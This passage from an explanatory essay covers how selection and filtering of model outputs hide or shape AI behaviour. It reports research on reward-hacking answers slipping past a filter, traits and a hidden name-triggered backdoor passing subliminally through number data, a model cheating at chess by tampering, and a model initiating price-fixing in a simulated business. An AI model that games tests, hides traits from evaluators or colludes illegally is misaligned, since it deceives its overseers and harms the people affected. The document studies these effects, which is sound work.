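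Suppose that, of 16 answers to a problem, six are successful hacks and the filter discards them. Of the other ten, four are correct, and three of those four also replace the test function. Training makes all four more likely, so the model learns to associate replacing the test function with success. When it later gets a problem it can't solve, it replaces the test function again, and the result is a hack.

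Discarding an answer also gives the model no training signal about it. A penalty would have made successful hacks less likely, but Wong and colleagues' filter only left them out of the calculation. A developer who looked only at the text that passed would see no successful hacks at any point in training, even in the four runs where the model produced many of them.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

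A stricter filter could have removed the suspicious reasoning in the first experiment and the needless test functions in the second, because a reader could recognise both. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection to the trait, is harder to filter.

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered out anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23–38% of the number data. Cloud's team fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal.

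Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature*, gives the main results for GPT-4.1. Students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another test, a misaligned teacher's student produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

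The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, which suggests that the numbers did not contain a message about owls that any model could decode. One hypothesis is that the teacher's system prompt works roughly like adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector would make the teacher favour owls and also slightly change which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights could match those numbers by learning a similar vector, and so come to favour owls too. In a different model, the change that best reproduces the numbers may have nothing to do with owls.

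Most of the numbers seem to carry no signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training removes most of the effect. A developer could in principle filter a data set this way, but would first need to know which traits to compare, and could not identify the tokens just by reading the numbers.

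A love of owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones:

| Trait | What the student trained on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated questions | 27.3% | 59.8% |
| Cheating at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% |

In the chess task, a model could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers steered the teacher so that it tried to cheat in every game. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers does not by itself encourage cheating.

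Another teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name. A test using only men's names would not have detected this behavior.

The chess and French students trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the single token the teacher wrote. The letter-counting student trained on ordinary text, from which the researchers had removed anything about spelling or counting letters.

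### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of a popular way to fine-tune models cheaply. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, the corrected version is

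W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, the effect was generally weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ranks and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning. The rank at which it peaked depended on the trait. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Apparently, a moderately constrained update can't reproduce the teacher's numbers without also picking up the preference for the animal, whereas a more flexible one can learn the numbers separately.

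The system prompt mattered just as much. The table shows how often Qwen students mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, they mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
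| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The last two rows show the same student, which talked about wolves almost every time under one standard prompt and almost never under another. In some students, the researchers removed most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on traits reliably. This fragility also makes it easy to miss, because an evaluator who tested the ChatGPT-prompted student with Qwen's usual prompt would have found no sign of it.

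The critique does not explain the original GPT-4.1 results. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish its method. *Beyond Owls* doesn't settle the matter either, since all its students used LoRA. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* mentions another group that also found the effect only with low-rank training, but treats this as how subliminal learning works, not as a reason to dismiss it. LoRA is common, so a problem confined to LoRA could still affect many models, but a developer who fully fine-tunes an open model on filtered text has much less reason to worry about it.

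### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In these experiments the teacher wrote the training text, but a selector's traits may reach the generator even though the selector writes nothing. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student by reinforcement learning, using scores from a language-model judge with a hidden preference. The student acquired the preference through the scores alone. The transfer stopped when they removed only the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the preference.

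The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Such a judge can have the same preference, but it raises and lowers the scores of different texts. A developer who builds the generator and the reward model from the same base model may therefore pass on preferences that nobody could see by reading the winning answers. A selector from another model family should reduce this risk, and also tends to catch more of the generator's mistakes.

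Choosing which existing texts to train a model on may be enough to pass hidden traits to it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which this happened, but it also describes subliminal learning as apparently brittle.

### How the choice of training examples changes behaviour

Selecting data can change a model's behaviour in more ordinary ways too. Developers who have more examples than they need often keep only the most useful ones, and judge the method by how well the model then performs. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, measured what else changes. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a tenth of a pool of about 300,000 examples, measured in tokens, and varied only the rule for choosing that tenth:

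| Rule for choosing examples | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average length in tokens | Flattery errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 184 | 24.7% |
| Most surprising to the model | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 202 | 28.5% |
| Highest quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 207 | 26.8% |
| Most diverse | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 189 | 25.4% |

A flattery error here means agreeing with a false premise or a leading opinion. The second and third rules produced models with nearly the same task score, but the models differed by about 8 percentage points in how often they refused harmful requests. A developer who compared only the task scores would have had little reason to prefer either rule.

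Training on examples selected for quality made the model wordier and more likely to refuse harmless requests. The mix of selected examples may explain this. Long answers were 1.68 times as common among them as in the whole pool, and refusals and other safety language were 1.47 times as common. The quality scores were evidently higher for long or cautious answers, though the developer may have wanted neither length nor caution.

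Zeng and colleagues say the mix of selected examples predicts the direction of such changes. Their figures support this for length and flattery, but less clearly for refusals. Safety language was also 1.25 times as common among the most surprising examples, but the model trained on them refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on a random selection. The team ran each rule only three times and reported error margins only for the task score, so differences of a point or two in flattery could be due to chance.

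They also tested a rule that chose high-quality examples while keeping length and the rates of refusal and agreement with the user close to those of the whole pool. The model trained on these examples had a task score of 71.4, refused 10.5% of harmless requests and wrote responses averaging 190 tokens. Most of the side effects of selecting for quality could therefore be avoided with almost no loss in performance, provided they were measured. Balancing only the topics of the examples helped much less with length.

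### Training for the best of several attempts

A developer who knows that a selector will choose among the model's answers can generate k answers during training and reward the model for the best one, rather than rewarding each answer for its own quality. This is roughly the reverse of BOND, which is meant to make one answer as good as the best of many. The aim here is a set with at least one good answer, and the typical answer matters only as far as it contributes to that.

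Simple arithmetic shows how the typical answer can get worse. Suppose a certain kind of software fault is in file A 60% of the time and in file B 40% of the time, and the model has no way to tell which. If it gets one attempt, it should always say A. If it gets two, and a perfect selector picks the right one, it does better by sometimes saying B. When it says A with probability q, its chance of success in k attempts is

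0.6 × (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ) + 0.4 × (1 − qᵏ).

For k = 2 this is highest at q = 0.6, and for k = 16 at about q = 0.51. The best possible model for each goal would perform as follows:

| Trained for | How often it says A | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in two | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Best of 2 | 60% | 52% | 76% | over 99.9% |
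| Best of 16 | 51% | 50% | 75% | over 99.9% |

This training greatly improves the answers users get when they run the model with a selector, but without one they get worse answers than ordinary training would have given them. The loss occurs because the model is uncertain which file contains the fault. If it could tell, it could name the right file every time and do equally well with or without a selector.

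For harmful answers, the main danger is that training stops improving the model too early. If h is the probability that a single answer is harmful, the chance that at least one of k answers is harmless is 1 − hᵏ. A small reduction in h raises this chance by k × hᵏ⁻¹ times the reduction, whereas ordinary training would count the reduction at its full value. With 16 attempts, the incentive to improve compares with ordinary training like this:

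| Harmful answers before the improvement | Strength of the incentive |
|---|---|
| 95% | 7.4 times as strong |
| 83% | About the same |
| 50% | 1/2,048 as strong |
| 30% | About 1/4,000,000 as strong |

Training for the best of 16 thus concentrates on the prompts where the model nearly always fails, which are also the ones a selector can't fix. If 30% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, this training barely lowers that rate and does little to stop other parts of training from raising it. A perfect selector would hide nearly all of these harmful answers, but if another company ran the same weights without it, its users would see a harmful answer to that prompt 30% of the time.

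## Products and publications that show people only selected outputs

Most people can't compare a system's answers with the ones it discarded. Two companies could make this comparison because they switched a selector on for some users and left it off for others.

### A selector trained to keep people talking

Chai is an app on which people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes trials on the app in which one model wrote four replies to each message and a much smaller model chose the one the user saw. The replies came from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland. The model that chose among them had 124 million parameters in most of the trials.

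The researchers took most of their training labels from what users did, using 50 million partial conversations. One scheme counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. Another did so unless the user pressed the button to regenerate the reply, and a third required both conditions. None of the schemes recorded why a user stopped, so a reply that bored someone and a reply that helped her say goodnight could both count as failures.

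To test a selector, the team ran A/B tests, assigning users at random to a version with the selector or a version without it. Short trials measured the average number of messages that users sent per conversation over about twelve hours. A longer trial followed new users for thirty days and recorded how many were still using the app. Compared with having no selector, the three schemes had these effects in the longer trial:

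| What the selector predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The results don't support that link. The selector behind the 30% figure lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the selector that lengthened them most improved retention least. The largest increase in length reported in the text of the results is 54%, for a system that also used a different generator.

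That system's generator was another version of GPT-J, which kept users talking 16% longer than Chai's own generator even without a selector. Adding the selector brought the increase to 54%, a gain of 38 percentage points. The same selector added 37 points with Chai's own generator, so its preference for replies that keep people talking had about the same effect with either generator.

Irvine and colleagues say that companies often want to optimise retention, so the selector served the company's aim. Users had some influence through the regenerate button, but the company decided how to use their behaviour. The generator had been trained to continue novels, not to keep customers, so a user who felt that her Chai companion wanted her to stay may have been noticing the selector's effect. Thoppilan and colleagues, who developed Google's LaMDA, also ranked replies by how interesting they were,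 but they wanted to separate this quality from the ability to keep a user talking.

Chai's users gave four stars out of four to 84% of the replies they rated. A selector that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well within the margin of error, while selectors that predicted ratings of at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9–10%. Selection seems to have helped mostly by avoiding bad replies.

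### A neighbour's words or ChatGPT's

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, sends its users emails that each contain one local post. For years the subject line was simply the first few words of the post. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Let AI Entertain You*, describe what happened when the company tried ChatGPT:

| How Nextdoor produced the subject line | Change in user sessions |
|---|---|
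| ChatGPT writes it | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts it from the post | −2.8% |
| A selector picks between ChatGPT's extract and the post's first words | +1% |

One post began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", and ChatGPT offered "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" ChatGPT's version is more informative, but it drew only 56% as many clicks as the post's opening words. The researchers thought it looked like marketing.

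The selector learned from about 50,000 earlier pairs of subject lines. A line won its pair if it got at least 10% more clicks per email, and ChatGPT's lines had won 40% of the pairs. On new pairs, the selector picked the winner 67% of the time. A general-purpose OpenAI model without this training picked the winner 42.5% of the time, which was worse than guessing.

The 1% gain can't be credited to ChatGPT alone, because the selector rejected most of ChatGPT's lines. If ChatGPT wrote the better line as often for the test posts as in the training data, the selector's reported error rates imply that it chose ChatGPT's line for only about 22% of the test posts. Most emails would then still have used the neighbour's own opening words.

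The winning lines also show what the selector favoured. One post began "Good morning neighbors," but ChatGPT extracted a later part, "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", and the selector chose it as the subject line. More people clicked on it, so the choice was right by the selector's standard, but nobody had asked the neighbour whether she wanted her breakup in the subject line. The company reused each winning line for everyone who received the post, about 600 people on average.

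Nextdoor also tried choosing among three or five of ChatGPT's lines. The selector scored the best of five 42% higher than a single line, but users were no more active than when it chose between two. The team suspected random noise. A selector that is wrong a third of the time could also produce this result by picking lines that it overrates.

### The best of ten unicorn stories

Readers of published AI text usually see one output and no comparison, so they know much less than Nextdoor's engineers. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 with a well-known example. A person wrote two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued them as a news story that quoted a biologist called Jorge Pérez.

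OpenAI disclosed that the story took ten tries, and Radford (2019), in the accompanying paper, labelled it "Cherry pick of 10 samples". In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI admitted to "meta-cherry-picking" because staff had chosen all the displayed samples by hand, although they considered them fairly representative. OpenAI also said that the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and that about half its samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus.

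In a forum thread with the same title as the announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, one commenter admired the model's "striking level of coherence" and thought its texts had a clear beginning, middle and end whatever the subject. One story chosen from ten can't support such a general claim. A model that wrote a story this good only once in 200 tries would still produce at least one in a batch of ten about 5% of the time. Even the chosen story had obvious faults, such as unicorns with four horns, and the other nine were probably less coherent if the staff were selecting for coherence.

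The GPT-2 paper also includes completions that nobody had picked. Six of them continue the same blog post about a chocolate cake. One is a plausible list of ingredients, while another gives personal rules about sugar and then moves on to a card with kittens on it. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2 at each setting, so anyone could check what the model typically wrote.

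In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a 1,172-word story about AI and grief, written by a model that OpenAI had not released, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Altman included the prompt but did not say how many drafts the model had written. Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* quotes the novelist Jeanette Winterson, who found beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding". If the story was a first draft, that quality is some evidence of how the model writes. But Altman said he admired how well the story captured the feel of metafiction, so if he chose it from fifty drafts, the quality Winterson praised may owe as much to his taste as to the model.

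### One essay from eight drafts

In September 2020, *The Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, describes how the newspaper made it. Liam Porr, a computer science student, had OpenAI's GPT-3 write eight articles, and the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The prompt asked for 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and supplied an introduction that included the words "I am here to convince you not to worry."

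The newspaper disclosed all this at the end of the piece. Charlie Beckett, a media professor, thought it odd that readers learned this so late, and some readers complained that they couldn't tell what GPT-3 could do by itself. Others took the headline literally. Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* described the piece as "written entirely by an AI" and presented the line about not worrying as GPT-3's argument. Smith, in *California Magazine*, attributed the same line to "the robotic author". The line came from the prompt, so both presented part of the assignment as the model's own aim.

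Fontanella-Khan defended the editing by saying her desk does the same with human writers. She could have printed one draft, but readers would have missed GPT-3's range of styles, from cheeky to earnest. She called the result representative of GPT-3's best outputs. That describes what GPT-3 could do with help, but readers still couldn't tell what it usually did.

Combining drafts can also create features that no single draft had. If the published essay changes tone from one paragraph to the next, GPT-3 may have written it that way, or the paragraphs may have come from different drafts. Looking for striking passages also favours unusual ones. Junkee's writer was alarmed by a remark about humans hating and fighting each other while the AI sits in the background. If each draft had a one-in-eight chance of containing a remark like that, an editor with eight drafts would have a 66% chance of finding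 at least one.

### Choosing a path through an essay

The Guardian's editor worked on finished drafts, but a curator can have much more influence by choosing while the model is still writing. One essay on a forum popular with AI researchers credits code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, as its author. The person who posted it gave the model little more than a heading to start from. A tool called Loom then displayed several possible continuations at a time, and the curator chose which one to extend.

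A curator who picks one of four continuations every 50 words would make 100 choices in a 5,000-word essay. The bits from these choices add up, as they do in Gwern's rounds of image selection, to at most 200. Choosing one of four finished essays provides at most 2 bits.

A note introducing the essay disclosed the model, the tool and some small edits, but the details were behind a spoiler warning and some people read the essay first. One took the style for normal academic prose. Several guessed partway through that a model had written it, helped by dead links and an unconvincing quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman. One critic thought the essay was meaningless, and that no amount of selection could find sense in the model's output. An admirer thought the curator had done most of the creative work. The curator agreed, and said that most of the ideas were their own, even though they had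 written almost none of the words and had never told the model about those ideas.

The arithmetic makes the curator's claim plausible but doesn't prove it. To check the claim, readers would need to see the rejected continuations, or the essay that the same model would produce with a different curator. The essay includes a passage about a human analyst who cut irrelevant sentences and fed the best ones back in, but the model appears to have written that passage too, so it isn't evidence of how anyone edited the essay.

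### LaMDA's feelings

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations that had convinced him that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA's replies included claims that it was a person and that death would scare it. Google put Lemoine on leave, and the story made international news.

Lemoine (2022), in *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, explained that he and a collaborator had combined several chat sessions and edited some of their own prompts, "but never LaMDA’s responses". Euronews (2022) repeated this assurance. TweakTown counted nine conversations from two days in March. Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient* reported that, according to a note in a leaked version, the authors had edited parts for readability and flow.

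Before Lemoine saw each reply, LaMDA had discarded many alternatives and kept only the highest-rated one. Google had described this selection in a technical paper, and the newsletter article *LaMDA Comes Alive?* pointed it out, but Lemoine's note did not mention it and people debating his edits overlooked it. Lemoine could truthfully say that he had left every reply unedited, because LaMDA made the selection before he saw them.

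*Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a senior researcher at Google, explains how LaMDA's replies were selected. The same neural network generated about twenty candidates for each reply and evaluated them. The user saw only the winner, or a blank if the network rejected them all. In one conversation about pets, Agüera y Arcas asked whether it was right to neuter puppies. LaMDA returned a blank, he typed "this seems to give you pause", and LaMDA replied that it had to go. A user who didn't know about the filter could easily have taken the blank for hesitation or distress.

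The selector also gave claims about feelings an advantage, because its ranking formula rewarded specific and interesting replies as well as sensible ones, though sensibleness counted three times as much as each of the other qualities. If a user asked LaMDA whether it is ever lonely, a vague "I don't know" might have probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.2 for specific and 0.1 for interesting, for a weighted total of 3.15. A vivid description of loneliness might have 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, for a total of 4.3, so the selector would choose it despite its slightly lower score for sensibleness. Agüera y Arcas gives a similar example from the training data, in which naming Hawaii as a favourite island received positive feedback and "I don't know" received negative feedback.

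Google's fact-checking method did not correct for this. Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to look up claims about the outside world, but exempted claims it made as part of an improvised persona, such as having baked three cakes last week. Claims about its own feelings would presumably have been exempt too.

Agüera y Arcas had received similar replies. When he asked whether LaMDA was a philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that acts like a person but has no inner experience, it answered that it had consciousness and feelings. He thought the exchange proved nothing and described LaMDA's talk of its preferences as "bullshitting", which it had in effect been trained to do. The similar replies are some evidence that the system tended to claim feelings, but he and Lemoine were both talking to a generator with a selector. Seeing the other 19 of the 20 candidates would not have settled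 whether LaMDA was conscious, but it could have shown which part the tendency came from. It would have come from the generator if those candidates had also claimed feelings, and mostly from the selector if they had said that LaMDA was a computer program.

### Products that make several attempts

By 2025 developers were charging extra for systems that make several attempts at a question in parallel. That July, xAI introduced Grok 4 Heavy as a system in which several agents work on the same question and compare their results. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said a majority vote would not be enough because often only one agent finds the solution. In August, Google released Deep Think to its highest-paying subscribers and described it as exploring many ideas at once, then revising or combining them before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is a more recent example.

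These products may combine several candidates rather than return one unchanged. The result may then resemble the Guardian essay, with parts from different drafts and an overall argument that appears in none of them. The user sees a single answer and can't tell whether the candidates agreed.

Developers have been more explicit about benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Anthropic described its method in 2025. The model makes several attempts, the system discards any that break the existing tests, and a scoring model picks the best of the rest. Anthropic reported results with and without this step:

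| Model | One attempt | Best of several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

Comparing one model's score with selection to another's score without it would be misleading. Sonnet 4 with selection did better than its successor without it, although the successor did better when both models were tested under the same condition. In 2024, OpenAI compared selection with random choice for its model o1. On problems from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, the system chose 50 programs per problem from a larger number of candidates and scored 213 points. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selector added 57 points.

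In these tests the selector has to recognise working code, so its other preferences matter little. They could matter much more when someone asks a premium chatbot whether to leave her husband. The developers do not explain in their descriptions what makes one answer to such a question better than another, and readers can't learn this from a coding benchmark.

Some programming tools let the user choose among several outputs. In June 2025 OpenAI's coding agent Codex began offering several solutions to the same task for the user to compare. The code editor Cursor later let users run up to eight agents at once. In December 2025 it added an automatic judge that recommends one of the results, so the judge in effect makes the selection for any programmer who always accepts its recommendation.

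### Is the chooser an author?

People who choose among generated outputs sometimes want legal credit for the result. The US Copyright Office considered their case in a January 2025 report on whether copyright can cover AI-generated works. It concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to count as authors of the output.

The U.S. Copyright Office's main example was an image of a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt specified all of these, but the system determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The Office reasoned that a user who accepts such an image accepts the system's interpretation of the prompt and does not become the author of the image's details.

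Revising a prompt repeatedly does not change this. The Office compared it to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over what each one contains. The user's effort doesn't matter, since copyright protects original expression and not hard work. The Office also rejected the argument that a user can become an author by adopting an output that matches what she had in mind. It compared choosing among outputs the user does not control to tending a garden.

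Some defended the chooser by pointing out that Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock still chose the colours, the layers and the placement of the paint, and physically carried out those choices himself. A better objection is that control comes in degrees. Picking one image from four gives a person very little control, but making a hundred successive choices, each affecting the next set of options, may give them a great deal. The Office partly allowed for this by saying that its conclusions could change if prompts came to provide more control.

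It also treats arranging outputs differently from picking one. A person who creatively selects and arranges generated material can own the copyright in the arrangement, but not in the generated parts. The day after the report appeared, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image that Kent Keirsey made by repeatedly regenerating small areas and choosing among the results. By this reasoning, picking the unicorn story from ten would not make anyone at OpenAI its author. The Guardian's editor would have a better claim, because she chose passages from eight drafts and arranged them.

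The courts have addressed only part of the question. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of an image. He also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. Jason Allen's 2024 lawsuit is more directly relevant. Allen says he entered at least 624 prompts to make the image *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and he is suing over the Copyright Office's refusal to register it without a disclaimer for the parts that AI generated.

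Even if Allen lost, he would still be responsible for choosing the picture. Copyright depends on who created the expression, but a person can be responsible for publishing something without being its author. For example, a newspaper that prints someone else's libellous letter may have to pay damages.

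## What developers report about models with and without their filters

A developer can run its own model with and without its filter, whereas readers of a hand-picked story can't see the rejected drafts. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, to vetted organisations only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both, a report of more than 300 pages on their behaviour in tests, therefore includes results for one generator with and without its selector.

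### A filter that switches models

When Fable's filter blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and a notice tells the user. The filter does not discard Fable's bad candidate and wait for a better one. Programmers who call the model from their own software get a refusal and a reason by default. For cyberattacks, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block anything suspicious. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier language models.

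Anthropic describes Fable's overall tendencies as a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's. In one test, each model tried to turn known crashes in Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If a filter caught 99% of such attempts at the start and passed them to Opus, users would succeed 9.6% of the time. If it caught 90%, they would succeed 16.8% of the time. Someone who saw only one of these filtered rates would not guess that Mythos 5 succeeds nearly nine times in ten without the filter.

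The mixture depends a lot on the topic. Anthropic found that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch. In about 440 investigations in which another AI tried to obtain harmful help, more than half of the conversations involved one. On a benchmark of attacks on the code that runs web pages in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Tests of the model without its filters therefore describe nearly everything that most Fable users see, but very little of what Fable does for someone who wants help with hacking.

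People who overlook the switch to a fallback model can misjudge the original one. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that when Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, users were sure it had got worse. Outside testers took a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, so Fable's weights did not produce those failures.

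### Which version each test measured

For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic chose the version to suit the test:

| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Without safeguards |
| Broad audit of misaligned behaviour, about 2,900 sessions | Without safeguards |
| Smaller audit of attempted misuse, about 440 sessions | With safeguards |
| Answers to harmful and harmless requests | Both |
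| Attempts to break the cyber safeguards | With safeguards, often on Opus 4.8 instead of Fable |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models also states in each section which version the company tested. OpenAI also runs its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without the system's safeguards.

A developer could make a product look better than it is by measuring its abilities without the filter and its safety with the filter, a combination that no customer can buy. Anthropic ran its main alignment audit on the bare model, which is the more demanding choice. Its capability scores are more open to objection. The blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* complains that nobody can buy the model that set the benchmark scores. Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards but keeps the others, and a separate programme gives biologists a model without the biology safeguards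 but with the cyber ones. Fable should do about as well as the bare model on benchmarks that never trigger a classifier, but on Terminal-Bench the difference was five points.

Anthropic's results for harmful and harmless requests are more useful for separating the components, because the same prompts went to each version:

| Version | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
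| Mythos 5, no safeguards | 97.09% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5 with classifiers | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5 with classifiers and the app's system prompt | 98.51% | 0.49% |

The new classifiers made no detectable difference to these requests, given the margins of error of about 0.2 points in the middle column. Most of the requests fall outside the areas the classifiers cover. The system prompt roughly halved the rate of harmful answers, from 3.1% to 1.5%, but also led to a few more needless refusals. This page of written instructions did more for Fable's record in the app than the much-publicised classifiers, though a user impressed by that record might credit the classifiers. A company that built its own product on Fable without those instructions would get the higher rate.

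Subtracting the scores of the audit with safeguards from those of the main audit would not isolate the filter's effect, because the audit with safeguards used only the misuse scenarios, one AI investigator instead of two, and a limit of 50 actions. Anthropic did publish how often the safeguards blocked a turn, a conversation or a whole investigation, so readers have acceptance rates for attempted misuse. To estimate what the filter hides, they would also need the failure rate among the blocked cases, as the section on usual behaviour explains. The simplest way to get it would be to run the model without safeguards on the same 440 scenarios under the same limits.

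### Does safety belong to the model?

Even complete figures for the model with and without its filters would not settle which set measures the AI's safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered by looking at a model alone. Safety depends on how people use the model, and the model often lacks that information. In their main example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and only the page it links to is malicious. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general.

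Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. Email scanners already catch phishing, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past requests, and hundreds of requests reveal much more about someone's purpose than one does.

Their argument also counts against many filters, because a classifier that reads the same conversation as the model lacks the same context. For example, a medical researcher and an attacker can ask the same question, so Anthropic initially had Fable's biology safeguard send most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. The system does better than the model only where it has information from outside the conversation. Anthropic gets such information by checking who users are before removing safeguards, and by keeping 30 days of traffic to look for attacks spread over many requests.

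The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts much of this but rejects the blanket conclusion, since some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their claim mainly to misuse. They made exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking.

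These exceptions matter for a question about values because a model can behave badly even when it has all the context it needs. Andon Labs had Fable 5 compete with other models in a simulated vending-machine business. Fable was the only one to initiate price-fixing, after describing it as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". More information about the user would not have made the price-fixing legal. The safeguards were on but never triggered, so the behaviour came entirely from the generator. This evidence is weaker because Fable also reasoned that its actions in the simulation couldn't hurt anyone real.

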